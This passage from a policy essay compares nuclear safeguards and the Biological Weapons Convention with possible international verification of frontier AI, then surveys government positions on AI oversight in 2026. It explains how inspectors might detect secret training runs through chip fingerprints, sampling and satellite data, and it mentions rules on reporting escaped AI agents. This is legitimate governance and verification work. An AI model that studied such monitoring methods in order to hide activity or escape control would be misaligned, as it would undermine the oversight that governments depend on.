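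Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can rely on physical measurements. For example, the agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could build a bomb. But its statute does not define "non-compliance", so its Board of Governors has to interpret the term.

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not disclosed. By November 2003 the agency had documented many years of undeclared work, including uranium enrichment, but the Board did not formally find Iran non-compliant. Britain, France and Germany had just persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and a finding could have ended the talks. By September 2005 Iran had resumed part of its uranium work and the diplomatic situation had changed. The Board then found Iran non-compliant, based on the breaches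 it had known about since the 2003 report. Twenty-two countries voted in favour, Venezuela voted against, and 12 abstained.

South Korea had also carried out undeclared experiments, including some enrichment. In 2004 the Board expressed serious concern about them but did not find non-compliance. The different treatment is defensible, because the South Korean quantities were tiny and the government cooperated. Still, a country could not have predicted from the text of its agreement which response it would get.

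The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, even though the agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them the next year.

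On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. It said Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Israel had presumably planned its attack well before the vote, but Iranian officials blamed the agency for helping to justify it. In July Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, which left inspectors knowing less about its uranium than they had before the finding.

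UN sanctions returned that September. The 2015 arrangement restored them after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Enforcement was the default, as it would be under the fifth step of the IAIO plan. Russia and China refused to accept the sanctions as valid, so the major powers still disagreed about what the arrangement required.

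This system would be much weaker against the leading AI countries. The five countries that the nuclear treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, do not have to accept the full safeguards that bind other members, and all five can veto Security Council action against themselves. Trager and colleagues point out that these powers all want to keep nuclear weapons away from everyone else, but that their interests in AI differ.

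### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, so whether its work is legal depends largely on its purpose. The treaty has no inspectorate and no standing body to decide what a given purpose justifies, so each country interprets the ban for itself, a practice called auto-interpretation.

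The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years some respected American scientists found this plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention allows a member to complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and the United States never filed a formal complaint.

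Outsiders learned the truth about the programme mainly from people inside it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then visited Sverdlovsk and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

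Later complaints also settled little. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and the treaty members who examined the evidence could not reach a definite conclusion. In 2022 Russia alleged that the United States was supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for Russia's Security Council resolution to investigate, while three countries voted against it and ten abstained. The allegation was weak, but the treaty had no trusted inspectors who could have examined the laboratories and confirmed this.

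Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and security secrets. AI developers and their home governments could make the same argument against inspections of AI systems.

| | IAIO | Altman's forum | Nuclear safeguards | Biological Weapons Convention |
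|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the norm | The IAIO, with governments and companies | The forum, under US leadership | Treaty members and the IAEA | Treaty members |
| Who interprets it | The IAIO for countries; national regulators for companies | Not settled | IAEA Board of Governors, by vote | Each country for itself |
| Who checks the facts | National regulators, which the IAIO audits | Independent experts, in some form | IAEA inspectors | No standing body |
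| Who can impose a consequence | Certified countries, through trade bans | Whoever controls access to the models | Security Council, usually subject to a veto | Security Council, subject to a veto |

### Which AI rules inspectors could check

Training a frontier model is easier to detect than growing anthrax, because it takes a large facility and a lot of electricity. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a developer would need about 29,000 chips to complete 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Those chips would draw roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes. Satellite images and electricity records would probably reveal such a site.

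Smaller training runs are easier to hide. Trager and colleagues use a threshold of 10²⁴ operations in their example, and 1,000 of the same chips would finish a run of that size in about a month. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with that little computation, inspectors will have far more sites to watch. A trained model is even harder to track, because its weights fit on a few hard drives.

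*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways inspectors might check how AI chips are used. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. Ben Harack, a co-author of the IAIO proposal, led another 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*. It assumes that governments will try to cheat, but concludes that inspectors could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. Both teams expect the work to need substantial investment, and Baker and colleagues caution that nobody has yet built or stress-tested some of the devices.

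Inspectors could, for instance, require chips to record occasional digital fingerprints of the model they are training. The developer would declare what it had trained, and inspectors would repeat short, randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. They would only need to examine a sample of the chips. If a developer used 1 percent of its chips for a secret project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of those chips about 95 percent of the time. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, and undeclared sites caused much of the trouble with inspections in Iran. To find a hidden data centre, they would need chip sales records, satellite images or an informant.

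Inspectors could also check much of a developer's compliance with its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the case relied on a filter that screens every request, they could confirm that the filter was running and was the version the developer had tested. They could use fingerprints to confirm that the model on sale was the one evaluators had examined. Secure hardware might let inspectors carry out this cross-border compliance audit without seeing the model's weights.

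An adequacy assessment judges whether the safety case is good enough. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers may widely deploy a powerful model only after someone has evaluated its risks to international security and found them manageable. Inspectors could confirm that the evaluation took place, but officials might disagree about whether the risks are manageable. An American official might accept a filter that blocks 98 percent of harmful requests because American companies would profit from the model, while an official in a country likely to suffer any resulting attacks might not. An agreement could leave that decision to the developer's government or give it to a common interpreter, and better monitoring of chips would not resolve who should decide.

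A first agreement would therefore be easier to enforce if it focused on rules that need little judgment, such as giving notice of large training runs or reporting escaped agents by a deadline. But governments may readily accept such rules because the rules change little, so Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's warning about treaties applies here too.

### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

No government has given an international body authority to certify frontier models or the countries that regulate them. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance brought all 193 member states together in Geneva in July 2026, but it is mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that, of the groups consulted beforehand, only governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most others ranked safety first. The UN's 40-member scientific panel could inform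 a common interpreter of the norms but does not want that role itself. It declines to recommend policies because its co-chairs think doing so would politicise its evidence.

On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement calling for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 20 countries and the European Commission supported it at launch. Jefferson Public Radio reported that the number of countries later rose to nearly 30. The statement also calls for UN members to "explore" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Someone would have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, which Anthropic and METR found difficult even when they largely agreed on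 the numbers.

Neither the United States nor China signed. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). After meeting Xi Jinping a few days later, he explained part of his reluctance: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he put the American lead at a year or more. A leading government could reasonably fear that rivals would use inspections to catch up, and the Soviet germ programme is a good reason not to rely on a rival's signature alone. But the leading country also has the most models that other countries have reason to worry about.

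US officials have been more willing to take part in talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended a meeting in Paris on 9 November that produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models and a public repository of non-sensitive results in standard formats. Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The commitments are not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work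 without regulators to follow it up.

China is building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes its aims as promoting cooperation and keeping AI development beneficial, safe and equitable. These aims fall well short of inspection or certification. No Western country has joined, and participants in the July discussion thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments.

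Xi has nonetheless called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, most recently in Shenzhen on 19 November, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. In September he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Bessent expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange methods for testing models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. If the two governments used similar tests, they would at least have fewer disagreements about facts.

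The one new substantive norm agreed by the United States and China has no body to interpret it and apparently no written text. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major military actions and how much human participation is enough. For example, it is unclear whether an officer who spends five seconds approving a model's list of targets is involved in the decision or only a formality.

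### Whether national certifiers could recognise one another

Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the others' certificates as if its own certifier had issued them. A developer would go through one full review instead of dozens, and its home government would not have to admit foreign inspectors. Chinese aviation law, for example, accepts foreign airworthiness certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the International Civil Aviation Organization's minimum standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body for electrical goods, has certification bodies review one another's work and forbids countries to repeat those bodies' tests.

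Both arrangements still rely on an international body to set the rules. Without a shared minimum standard, developers could seek certification in the most lenient country, much as they might choose the most lenient private verifier. Requiring developers to use the certifier in their home country would prevent this, but that certifier might favour a national champion. Countries would need to keep the right to suspend recognition of each other's certificates, as foreign regulators did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA acted.

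Countries could recognise each other's test results more easily than each other's verdicts. Suppose a thorough evaluation costs $5 million and judging the results costs $500,000. Ten countries would spend $55 million in total if each did both, but $10 million if they shared one evaluation and judged the results separately. The repository in the Paris Call could support this if signatories published enough detail. Sharing would also suit governments that want to keep their own approach. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries might monitor models differently, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

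A group of countries with similar views on acceptable risk could go further and accept each other's verdicts. If its members also refused to buy models without a certificate, the group would be a small version of the IAIO. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the UN, told Jefferson Public Radio that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the joint statement's safety guidelines. This would work best if the members together made up a market too large for developers to give up, and if they agreed on who would settle disputes over what the guidelines mean.

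The United States and the EU cannot yet recognise each other's certificates, because neither the US's CAISI nor the EU's AI Office issues any. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects an international evaluation framework to be very hard to create until the United States has a domestic one.
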